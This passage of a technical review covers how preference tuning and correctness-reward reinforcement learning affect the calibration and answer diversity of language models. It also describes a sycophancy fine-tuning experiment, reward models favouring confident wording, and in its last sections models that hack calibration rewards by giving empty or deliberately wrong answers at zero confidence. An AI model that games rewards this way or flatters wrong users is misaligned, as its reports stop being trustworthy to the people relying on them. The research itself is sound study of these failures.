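| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 0.062 → 0.421 | 0.197 → 0.416 | 0.250 → 0.243 |
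| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.103 → 0.245 | 0.142 → 0.245 | 0.197 → 0.190 |

Before tuning, all six models beat the constant forecast. Afterwards, four of the six did worse than it.

The paper describes scoring all four options of each question. If the four probabilities add up to one, that method cannot give an average squared error of 0.416 at an accuracy of 58%. The figures make sense if only the chosen answer was scored, as the last column assumes. Most of the accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests a sample of five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. A sample that small leaves the accuracy gains uncertain, but it is enough to establish changes in ECE as large as Gemma's.

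The tuned models had also received their questions in a different format, the chat template, which uses markers to separate the user's messages from the assistant's. To isolate the template's effect, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran the tuned models with the plain prompt. On average, tuning alone added 13.1 percentage points to ECE and the template added another 2.7, so most of the increase came from the change in the weights.

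Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trace this overconfidence to what they call preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a model that matched them would give the preferred answer 70% of the probability it assigns to the pair. Preference tuning typically pushes this share above 70%. The researchers argue that the effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct.

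Xiao and colleagues tested four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on a mix of MMLU, medical exam questions (MedMCQA) and elementary science questions (OpenBookQA). Three had gone through DPO and one through RLHF, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of their token probabilities ranged from 0.142 to 0.201. This range does not describe tuned models in general, because the researchers chose these models for their poor calibration and left out the official Llama 3.1 8B, whose calibration was decent.

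Fine-tuning doesn't always worsen calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared versions of LLaVA and Qwen-VL, which answer questions about images, before and after fine-tuning. Calibration got worse on some data sets but improved on more of them.

A direct attempt to cause the damage also had little effect. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to agree with users who are wrong. The reward was +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, with up to 0.5 more for words that express certainty. After 750 training steps, the ECE of the option-letter probabilities on 1,000 MMLU questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 before training and 0.099 for a control model fine-tuned on correct trivia answers. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the experiment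 did not show the collapse named in the title.

The sycophancy training may have been too weak. Before it began, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo attributes the small effect partly to an instruction-tuned model's resistance. This suggests that the "base" model in the comparison had already been through post-training and may have lost some calibration then.

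### Agreement between samples

Token probabilities are an awkward measure of confidence for open-ended questions because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts that mean the same thing. So in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA) and math problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2).

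Pre-trained models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through the training objective. Suppose a pre-trained model gives its most common answer in 70% of samples, but such answers are right only 60% of the time on similar questions. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would reduce the model's prediction loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over the meanings of its answers exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. Pre-training should find these adjustments if they are easy to learn, which requires that the network can predict the distribution of its own answers before it generates the first word.

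The explanation covers pre-training and SFT, which both minimize prediction loss, but gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or correctness-reward RL. In one model family where the stages could be compared separately, Mistral 7B and a version with SFT were both fairly well calibrated, but a version with SFT followed by DPO was significantly worse. This is better evidence that preference tuning harms calibration than a comparison of pre-trained and finished models, which differ in every stage of post-training.

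Calibration over meanings can also fail without tuning. Pre-trained models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step on mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the most common answer was nearly always right but often had only a weak plurality. The theory's condition doesn't hold here because the model can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. To check this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 models to predict each model's distribution of answers from the question alone. The original models tended to be poorly calibrated where the add-ons predicted poorly.

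### Confidence that the model writes out

The good results for stated confidence in 2023 were not conclusive, because preference tuning also affects the numbers that a model writes. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models cause the overconfidence. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set in which one answer of each pair is known to be better, and attached a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

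A reward model called ArmoRM preferred the worse answer in 8% of pairs when no confidence scores were attached, and in 59% when the worse answer had a high score and the better one a low score. When the same bad answer appeared twice with different confidence scores, ArmoRM preferred the copy with the higher score 87% of the time. A model trained with DPO, which can also serve as a reward model, showed a much weaker bias, preferring the higher-scored copy 59% of the time.

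Preference tuning can also make a model's wording overconfident. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave average scores of 4.0 to plain answers, 0.8 to answers that expressed certainty and −1.9 to answers that expressed doubt. In a test, people relied on answers that expressed doubt only about 10% of the time, so the reward model may have learned to penalize hedging from human judgments.

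Leng and colleagues then trained two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used for RLHF. They measured stated confidence before and after training on six question sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 24 comparisons. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in 11 comparisons and fell in 13, according to their results table, and on average across all 24 it fell by 0.016. They nevertheless write that PPO worsened calibration.

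Accuracy explains the discrepancy. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE and accuracy gives the mean confidence. On GSM8K with reasoning, Llama's ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257 while its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, which implies a mean confidence of 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after. The same sum rose in all 24 comparisons, by about one percentage point on average, while accuracy rose by 2.7 points. PPO made the models state higher confidence, as the bias in the reward models would suggest, but ECE often didn't reflect this because the models also answered more questions correctly.

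Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had each model judge all four options of every question. One option in four is correct, so the outcomes were the same before and after tuning. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.39 before tuning and 0.61 after it in the chat format. A model that answered "100%" every time would score 0.75, because it would be wrong on three options out of four.

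They also found that confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They put the same answer either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. When it was in the assistant's message, stated percentages were 18 points higher on average, and ratings on a verbal scale were 27 points higher. The confidences for the four options of one question should add up to 100%, but they totaled between 198% and 315% in the assistant's message and between 135% and 243% in the user's, depending on the method. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with an 11-point gap in its stated percentages.

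### The argument that only the style changed

Some people reply that a tuned model still represents its uncertainty, but its token probabilities now measure something else. Suppose a network's information supports "Canberra" at 80% and "Sydney" at 20%. A pre-trained model imitates text, so its token probabilities should be close to those figures. But a user who asks for the capital of Australia doesn't want to hear "Sydney" one time in five. The helpful policy is to give the likelier answer every time, and a good reward model would score it higher.

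The algebra is short. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that gives the likelier answer with probability s earns qs + (1 − q)(1 − s) on average, where q is the chance that the answer is right. For any q above one half, this is highest at s = 1. RLHF usually adds a penalty, with some weight β, for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model gave the answer with probability q, the best policy is

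logit(s) = logit(q) + (2q − 1)/β

With β = 0.3, an answer supported at 80% gets a token probability of 0.97, and one supported at 60% gets 0.75. Both probabilities are overconfident if we read them as beliefs, but the better-supported answer still has the higher one, and anyone who knew β could calculate q from the token probability.

The argument therefore has three premises:

1. A tuned model's token probability measures what it chooses to say and not what it believes.
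2. A simple rescaling restores calibration.
3. The ranking of right and wrong answers survives.

The second and third premises follow from the formula only because the reward in the example depends on correctness alone. If the reward also depends on tone, length or the position of an option, two answers with the same support can end up with different probabilities. No single map could then undo the change, and the ranking could get worse.

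The first premise is well supported. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory ties calibration to prediction loss, and preference tuning replaces that loss with a different objective. Kadavath and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to concentrate probability on whatever earns the most reward. The premise also explains why token probabilities and sampling agreement become less reliable together, since both describe how often the model would give an answer.

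If preference tuning had changed only the model's choice of words, however, asking the model directly for its confidence should reveal the old uncertainty. That worked fairly well for GPT-4 on TriviaQA. It worked badly for the six open models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, which the bias in the reward models gives some reason to expect. A stated confidence is also part of the model's output, so tuning may change it too. Even if a token probability no longer represents a belief, the model may not have kept an accurate belief elsewhere.

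### How far rescaling gets

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used the confidence of pre-trained models to correct the confidence of tuned ones, without labelled answers. This cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a Llama 3.1 8B model tuned with SFT and DPO from 0.252 to 0.054, and that of GPT-4o from 0.212 to 0.070.

Xiao and colleagues got less from ordinary temperature scaling. It lowered their four models' ECE from 0.142–0.201 to 0.060–0.113 on questions like those used for fitting. On ARC-Challenge, a different set of science questions, Vicuna 7B's ECE fell from 0.085 to 0.022, but Olmo 2 7B's only fell from 0.133 to 0.116. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, conclude that the shift after RLHF varies too much for a single temperature to correct. They predict a separate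 temperature for each token and report calibration 10% to 50% better than earlier methods. Their method uses features of the text as well as the model's confidence, so its success doesn't show that RLHF only rescaled that confidence.

After a more flexible correction called matrix scaling, fitted on 200 questions and tested on 800, the sycophantic model had an ECE of 0.042, the control model 0.037, and the model with no extra training 0.060. Sahoo interprets the gap between the sycophantic and control models as damage that recalibration could not remove. This seems hard to reconcile with the model with no extra training having a higher ECE than both.

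Xiao and colleagues also argue that calibration sometimes cannot be restored without losing accuracy. They set a threshold at the highest accuracy that current methods could reach with an ECE of zero. Models below it are in the "calibratable" regime, where perfect calibration need not reduce accuracy, while models above it are in the "non-calibratable" regime, where by definition ECE cannot be zero.

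They placed their four tuned models in the first regime. Fine-tuning on the answers to 3,000 questions brought ECE down to between 0.024 and 0.065, and accuracy rose slightly. A second method also trained the models to predict the text of the questions and added a penalty for miscalibration. Its results were meant to illustrate the other regime:

| | Tuned model | Fine-tuned on answers | Also trained on question text |
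|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B, accuracy | 62% | 64% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B, ECE | 0.195 | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| Mistral 7B, accuracy | 63% | 65% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B, ECE | 0.201 | 0.065 | 0.098 |

Training on question text without the penalty gave about 90% accuracy but poor calibration. Training on the penalty alone made a model guess at random, with 25% accuracy and an ECE near zero.

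These results show a trade-off between training methods, not a limit on recalibration. Assigning a constant confidence, as in Chidambaram and Ge's experiment, would bring any model's ECE to about zero without changing its answers. It would, however, worsen discrimination, which the two regimes leave out. The large accuracy gains also didn't appear on every benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, the two methods were within 1.4 percentage points for all four models.

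### Whether the ranking survives

The third premise matters most for the question of style, and most of these studies did not test it:

| Study | Reading of confidence | Discrimination in the main results |
|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Token probability | AUROC for pre-trained models, none for the RLHF model |
| GPT-4 report | Token probability | None |
| Tian and colleagues | Sampling agreement, stated confidence | Accuracy on the most confident answers |
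| Leng and colleagues | Stated confidence | AUROC |
| Xiao and colleagues | Token probability | None |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Sampling agreement over meanings | None |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Token probability, stated confidence | None, but Brier scores |
| Sahoo | Token probability | None |

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) supports the premise, at least for multiple-choice questions. The premise also needs a comparison of the model before and after tuning, because a ranking can become weaker and still predict correctness.

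Tian and colleagues compared the token probabilities of Llama 2 70B before and after RLHF. RLHF generally worsened both ECE and their measure of discrimination, which they call AUC. This measure averages the accuracy on the most confident answers as the share of questions answered grows, so unlike AUROC, it also depends on overall accuracy.

In Leng and colleagues' experiment, AUROC fell in 15 of the 24 comparisons, but the average fell only from 0.560 to 0.555. Before PPO, the stated confidences barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so there was little separation to lose. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute the premise for these models.

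Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report AUROC, but Murphy's identity gives some idea of discrimination from their Brier scores. In one test, they showed each model all four options in turn and asked whether each was correct. They took the probability of the token "true" as the confidence. Because one option in four is right, the uncertainty term is 0.1875 for every model, and resolution is 0.1875 plus reliability minus the Brier score. Reliability is at least the square of ECE, as in the earlier comparison of scoring rules. For Llama 3.1 70B this gives:

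| Llama 3.1 70B | ECE | Brier score | Resolution, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 0.027 | 0.099 | 0.089 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 0.074 | 0.103 | 0.090 |
| Tuned, chat template | 0.113 | 0.183 | 0.018 |

With the plain prompt, the tuned model's Brier score is nearly as good as the pre-trained model's although its ECE has almost tripled, as we would expect from the style argument. In the chat format, 0.018 is only a lower bound on resolution. But for resolution to be as high as 0.089, the reliability term would have to be 0.084. With an ECE of 0.113, that would require gaps of about 0.74 between confidence and frequency on some 15% of the judgments, and almost none on the rest. This is possible but unlikely, so the model probably separated right from wrong options less well in the chat format. The weights were the same in both cases, so the information was still in the network,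 but the chat format kept it out of the answers.

The same data show why good calibration before tuning can be misleading. The pre-trained Gemma 3 4B had the lowest ECE of the six models in this test, at 0.021, but its confidence hardly distinguished the options. Its Brier score was 0.188, no better than giving every option 25%. Tuning raised its ECE to 0.655 in the chat format.

Leng and colleagues' first remedy for overconfidence retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. It lowered ECE relative to ordinary PPO in 23 of 24 comparisons but raised AUROC in only 13. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Mistral answering without reasoning reached an ECE of 0.011, but its AUROC was 0.509, little better than the 0.5 of a constant forecast.

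When they built the same preference into DPO, starting from a Mistral 7B model already trained with DPO, AUROC rose in all 12 comparisons. On GSM8K with reasoning, it rose from 0.525 to 0.718, while further DPO on the same answers without confidence scores reached only 0.595. No relabelling of the original stated confidences could have produced that gain. The model could evidently learn to rank its answers much better than those confidences did, but only with new training.

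## Mode collapse: when rewards for correctness sharpen the answers

In correctness-reward RL, a program checks each answer, so there is no reward model to pass on a bias toward confident wording. Models trained this way still become more confident, and their samples become more alike. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of responses, often eight, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then computes

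advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

and makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight responses are right, their advantage is 1.73, and the other six have −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no direct effect on the weights.

### Qwen3-8B before and after GRPO

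In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. Its mean confidence on AIME24, the 2024 papers of a US mathematics competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. They apparently computed confidence from token probabilities. According to their results table, overconfidence error on AIME24, a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.431 to 0.505. They also report a rise from 0.312 to 0.362 for AIME24, but the table lists those figures as averages over five sets of problems.

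AIME24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. Sampling each one eight times reduces sampling noise but adds no new problems. The confidence curve and the results table also can't be based on the same measure. ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which is about 0.55 for a confidence of 0.98 and the trained model's accuracy of 42.5%, but the table gives an ECE of 0.370. The rise in confidence is believable because other teams have found it too, but its exact size is uncertain.

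The averages over all five sets are more informative:

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE, token probability | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Overconfidence error, token probability | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC, token probability | 0.776 | 0.749 |
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.609 | 0.532 |

The AUROC of 0.776 is the mean of the five listed values; the paper gives 0.796. ECE improved on both readings of confidence because accuracy rose so much. Overconfidence error exceeds ECE here, which is impossible under the formula Ma and colleagues give, so they probably computed it another way.

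The AUROC of stated confidence fell on all five sets, and the AUROC of token probability fell on four of the five. After training, the stated confidences barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Part of this drop may be harmless, because AUROC can fall when a model learns the answers to questions it used to be unsure about.

### Why the samples concentrate

Ma and colleagues argue in a proposition that the reward itself forces the collapse. Without a term that rewards variety, they argue, any optimal model puts all its probability on one trajectory (a complete response). Expected reward is the total probability of the correct responses, so it is linear in the probabilities. A linear function reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible distributions, where the model always writes the same response.

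However, other policies can also earn the maximum reward. If a question has two correct derivations, a model that uses each half the time earns an average reward of 1, the same as a model that always uses the first. According to the paper's own appendix, any mixture of correct responses is optimal, and Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove this in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. If all these mixtures earn the same reward, a collapse among correct responses must come from the training dynamics.

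Lochab and colleagues describe a feedback loop. Suppose a model uses one correct derivation 60% of the time and another 20% of the time. On average, a group of eight responses will contain 4.8 copies of the first and 1.6 of the second. Every correct response has the same advantage, so the first derivation gets three times as much reinforcement. Its lead grows, and later groups contain more copies of it. Once a derivation's probability is far below one in eight, most groups don't include it, and it loses probability whenever the others gain.

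They tested this in a toy environment with three correct outputs, where they could observe the whole distribution during training. Nearly all the probability ended up on the correct output that had been most likely at the start. When all outputs started out equally likely, the probability still concentrated on one, but which one was arbitrary.

When the model can't reliably distinguish which of two answers is right, always giving the one more likely to be right earns the most reward on average, as in the algebra for preference tuning. Correctness-reward RL therefore directly favours confident guessing. The loss of alternative derivations is a side effect of how it samples.

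### Entropy loss

Researchers usually track concentration through entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p · log p

An entropy of zero means that the next token is certain. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in training unless they intervened, and that performance R followed

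R = −a · e^H + b

with a and b fitted to the data. On this account a model pays for performance with entropy, and it can't improve beyond b − a, the value at H = 0. Entropy falls when training reinforces tokens that were already likely and rises when it reinforces rare ones. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the team's summary in the documentation of a training library, reports that limiting the updates which reduce entropy most raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model on seven mathematics sets from 45.8 to 52.2.

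Later experiments weaken the idea that a given gain in accuracy comes with a fixed loss of entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) used an adjustable bonus to hold entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose, and ended higher than in the run without the bonus. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy close to zero early on, but its 7-billion-parameter model reached 71.0% on the MATH500 problems. Another model, trained with one of Cui and colleagues' methods for preserving entropy, fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as its responses reached the length limit before giving a final answer.

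Entropy can change even when there is nothing to learn. GRPO clips its updates, which limits how far one step can change a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the clipping settings shift entropy even when the rewards are random. A fall in entropy between two checkpoints is therefore a reason to look for mode collapse, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned anything.

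The link between entropy and overconfidence is better supported. Jin and colleagues trained the same model under four settings, which ranged from penalizing entropy to rewarding it. The more entropy a run lost, the more overconfident its model became. The gap between the average log-probabilities of right and wrong responses also narrowed, which Jin and colleagues interpret as the model getting worse at distinguishing them. But halving every log-probability would halve the gap without changing the order of any two responses, so the narrowing could be due to a change of scale.

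### Sharpening without learning

Sharpening can raise accuracy even if the model learns nothing. Take 100 questions with two possible answers each. On every question, the old checkpoint gives its favoured answer in 60% of samples, and that answer is right on 60 of the 100 questions. A single sample is then right with probability

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Suppose training only sharpens the model, so that it now gives the favoured answer every time. Accuracy rises to 60%, but a majority vote over many samples from the old checkpoint would have given the same 60 right answers. The table adds a checkpoint that has learned something and hasn't sharpened:

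| | Old | Sharpened | Better informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples giving the favoured answer | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Questions where that answer is right | 60 | 60 | 75 |
| Single-sample accuracy | 52% | 60% | 55% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| Brier score of sampling agreement | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

A team that tracked only single-sample accuracy would choose the sharpened checkpoint over the better-informed one. Sharpening worsens the Brier score of sampling agreement because the favoured answer is right 60% of the time, which matches an agreement of 0.6 but not 1.0. In this example, agreement was the same on every question from the start, so recalibration would bring the score back to 0.24. In a real model, agreement varies between questions, and recalibration can't restore those differences once full sharpening has erased them.

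We can describe pure sharpening as raising each answer's old probability to a power γ greater than 1 and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ

This never changes the order of the answers, so the most common answer to each question stays the same. As γ grows, the new checkpoint's single answers increasingly match the old checkpoint's majority answers. The test is therefore to compare the new checkpoint's single-answer accuracy with the old checkpoint's majority-vote accuracy. In the example, this comparison reduces the 8-point gain to zero.

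The test works best when the new checkpoint nearly always gives the same answer. The better-informed checkpoint in the table would fail it, with 55% against 60%, because it still varies its answers. The test can also pass a checkpoint that hasn't improved. If a model gives the right answer in 99% of samples on half the questions and in 40% on the other half, with two possible answers to each, its single samples are right 69.5% of the time but its majority vote is right only 50% of the time. It would therefore pass the test without changing at all. Comparing the majority votes of both checkpoints avoids both errors, since sharpening can't change either vote.

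The votes need many samples. With 25 samples, an answer that the model gives 60% of the time wins the vote only about 85% of the time, so the old checkpoint would score about 57% instead of 60%. With 101 samples, it would score 59.6%. Using too few samples therefore understates the old checkpoint's score and makes the new one look as if it has learned something.

In a long derivation, sharpening each step is different from sharpening the final answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the probability of completing a chain of steps shrinks exponentially with its length. If ten steps each succeed 90% of the time, the model reaches the right answer 35% of the time, and a common wrong answer might outvote the right one. At 98% per step, the model reaches the right answer 82% of the time, so that answer wins the vote. The paper argues that training can open up previously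 inaccessible reasoning paths in this way. One control is to sample the old checkpoint at a lower temperature, which sharpens every token without training. If its majority vote improves as much as the new checkpoint's, training has probably added little beyond sharpening.

### The dispute over pass@k

Much of the debate about whether correctness-reward RL adds ability uses a different measure. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is right. If each sample is right with probability p, then

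pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that the model solves in 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of 99.4%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after correctness-reward RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics set, with 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems before training than after. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

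They conclude that the training made existing solutions easier to sample but didn't create new ones. On AIME24, the original model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. The original also assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, although this check covered only two problems. Lower entropy was only part of the cause, since the trained model still fell short of the original after they raised its sampling temperature to match the original's entropy. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, did raise the whole pass@k curve.

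A high pass@k may reflect guessing. In the example with two-answer questions, the old checkpoint has a pass@10 of nearly 100% and the sharpened one stays at 60% for every k, although neither knows more than the other. Guessing is harder on AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but 256 random guesses would still include the right answer 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' reasoning on the hardest solved problems. On GSM8K, the original model produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23. The same crossover appeared on programming tasks with unit tests, where guessing rarely works.

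*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a sample as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. By this stricter measure, training improved results at every k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that pass@k gives the same credit for one lucky success as for a reliable method, and proposes counting the problems a model solves at or above a chosen success rate.

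A falling total may also hide gains. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model came to solve some of them during training, but it stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. Some of this movement is luck, since a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. There is stronger evidence of gains from training only on problems with no success in eight attempts, which raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult sets.

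They attribute this to ordinary training continuing too long on problems the model can already solve. From the fifth to the twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, so these later updates mostly sharpened the model. Some of the early gain in pass@1 may not have come from better reasoning either. Yuan and colleagues found that accepting a correct final answer anywhere in the response raised the original model's scores on every set, so training had partly taught the model to put its answers in the format the grading software required.

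In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) predicts which problems a model becomes unable to solve during training. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, all eight responses in a group fail 92% of the time. Every advantage is zero in those groups, so nothing reinforces the rare solution, while updates from easier problems change the shared weights and can make it rarer. In a study of 3,000 problems, the losses were concentrated among those the original model solved rarely but not never. Zhou reduced these losses by keeping the model close to its original distribution on such problems.

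The evidence supports a mixture of sharpening, some new solutions and some forgetting. These experiments mostly used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so we can infer little from them about what longer training adds to larger models. Yue and colleagues discuss majority voting but use pass@k because they want to measure a model's limits. Majority voting is more relevant for deciding whether a checkpoint's usual answers have improved.

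### Typicality bias in preference data

Preference tuning can sharpen answers even when none of them is more correct than the others. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute this to typicality bias, people's tendency to prefer familiar text. Using 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct, they tested whether the raters found the more typical response more helpful. They measured typicality as the log-probability a pre-trained model assigns to the text. Typicality had a positive weight in predicting helpfulness, 0.57 with one pre-trained model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

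If the reward is a response's true quality plus α times its log-probability, and RLHF penalizes departures from the starting model with weight β, the best policy is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ · exp(quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good responses, the quality term cancels and only the sharpening from the previous example remains. With γ = 3, probabilities of 60% and 40% become 77% and 23%. Typicality breaks ties, so the effect is strongest where many answers are acceptable, as with a joke about coffee. The fitted weights can't directly replace α in this formula, because they apply to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the total.

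A model whose samples have collapsed has not necessarily lost the alternatives. When *Verbalized Sampling* asked models for five responses with a probability for each, diversity in creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with direct requests. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found a similar contrast. When a prompt called for an even spread over several options, the models chose the same one in more than 94% of calls. For such a model, a sampling agreement near 1.0 reveals very little about its uncertainty, so asking for the distribution directly is worthwhile.

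According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models have the opposite problem to mode collapse, and their answers are more varied than the distribution they should match. Some model families lose most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO, so someone who compares only the first and last checkpoints can blame the wrong stage.

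### When less variety is harmless

Sharpening is useful when a question has one right answer, the model already favours it, and the user will see only one response. In the example with 100 questions, someone who takes one sample per question gets 60 right answers instead of 52. Losing alternative derivations does little harm if they all lead to the same answer, since sampling agreement depends only on the answers.

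Losing variation between samples matters more when someone uses that variation. Agreement between samples no longer helps identify wrong answers, because the sharpened checkpoint has an agreement of 1.0 on its 40 wrong answers as well as its 60 right ones. A system that draws many samples and checks them with a program loses the rare correct solutions, and further reinforcement learning has fewer alternatives to reinforce. Some tasks also need more than one answer, such as listing the illnesses that could explain a set of symptoms.

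One remedy is to reward sets of answers. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that using pass@k as the reward raises pass@k without lowering pass@1. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to write three different answers in one response, with a reward for each correct one. They compared it with a model that ordinary correctness-reward RL had trained to give one answer:

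| Medical diagnosis (DDXPlus) | Correct answers found | Accuracy of one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for one answer, sampled three times | 0.62 | 50% |
| Trained for one answer, asked for three | 0.67 | 42% |
| Trained for three answers | 0.79 | 42% |

For the models that list three answers, the last column shows the accuracy of the first answer. That answer was right less often than a single sample from the ordinary model, but asking the ordinary model for three answers caused the same drop. The new training therefore helped the model find more of the correct diagnoses without further reducing the accuracy of its first answer. On programming tasks, training for three answers also raised the accuracy of a single answer, from 29% to 49%.

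## Confidence collapse under rewards for calibration

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers gives a model no incentive to state its confidence accurately. A calibration reward adds that incentive by scoring the stated confidence against whether the answer is correct. This reliably reduces overconfidence, but a model can get most of the extra reward by stating its average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

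### The RLCR reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

reward = y − (q − y)²

At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. If the answer is right with probability p, the algebra for the Brier score gives

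expected reward = p − (p − q)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (p − q)²

For any given answer, the model does best by reporting honestly, with q = p. Its average reward is then p², which rises with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Under this reward, a right answer earns exactly 2q more than a wrong one given at the same confidence q. The difference is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.2 at 0.1, so the reward provides little incentive to improve on questions where the model's confidence is low. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would largely cancel this difference in scale, but Damani and colleagues left that step out.

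### When deliberate errors pay

The correctness term is essential. Without it, an honest report earns −p(1 − p), which is highest when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and a model can easily make sure its answer is wrong. When Damani and colleagues took a model that had been through correctness-reward RL and trained it further on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its Brier score was perfect and its ECE was zero.

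The correctness term must also be large enough. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, studied what they call confidence reward hacking, in which a model answers wrongly on purpose so that its low confidence will be accurate. A deliberate error at a confidence of 0 earns zero under all three rewards below. The table gives the average reward for an honest attempt:

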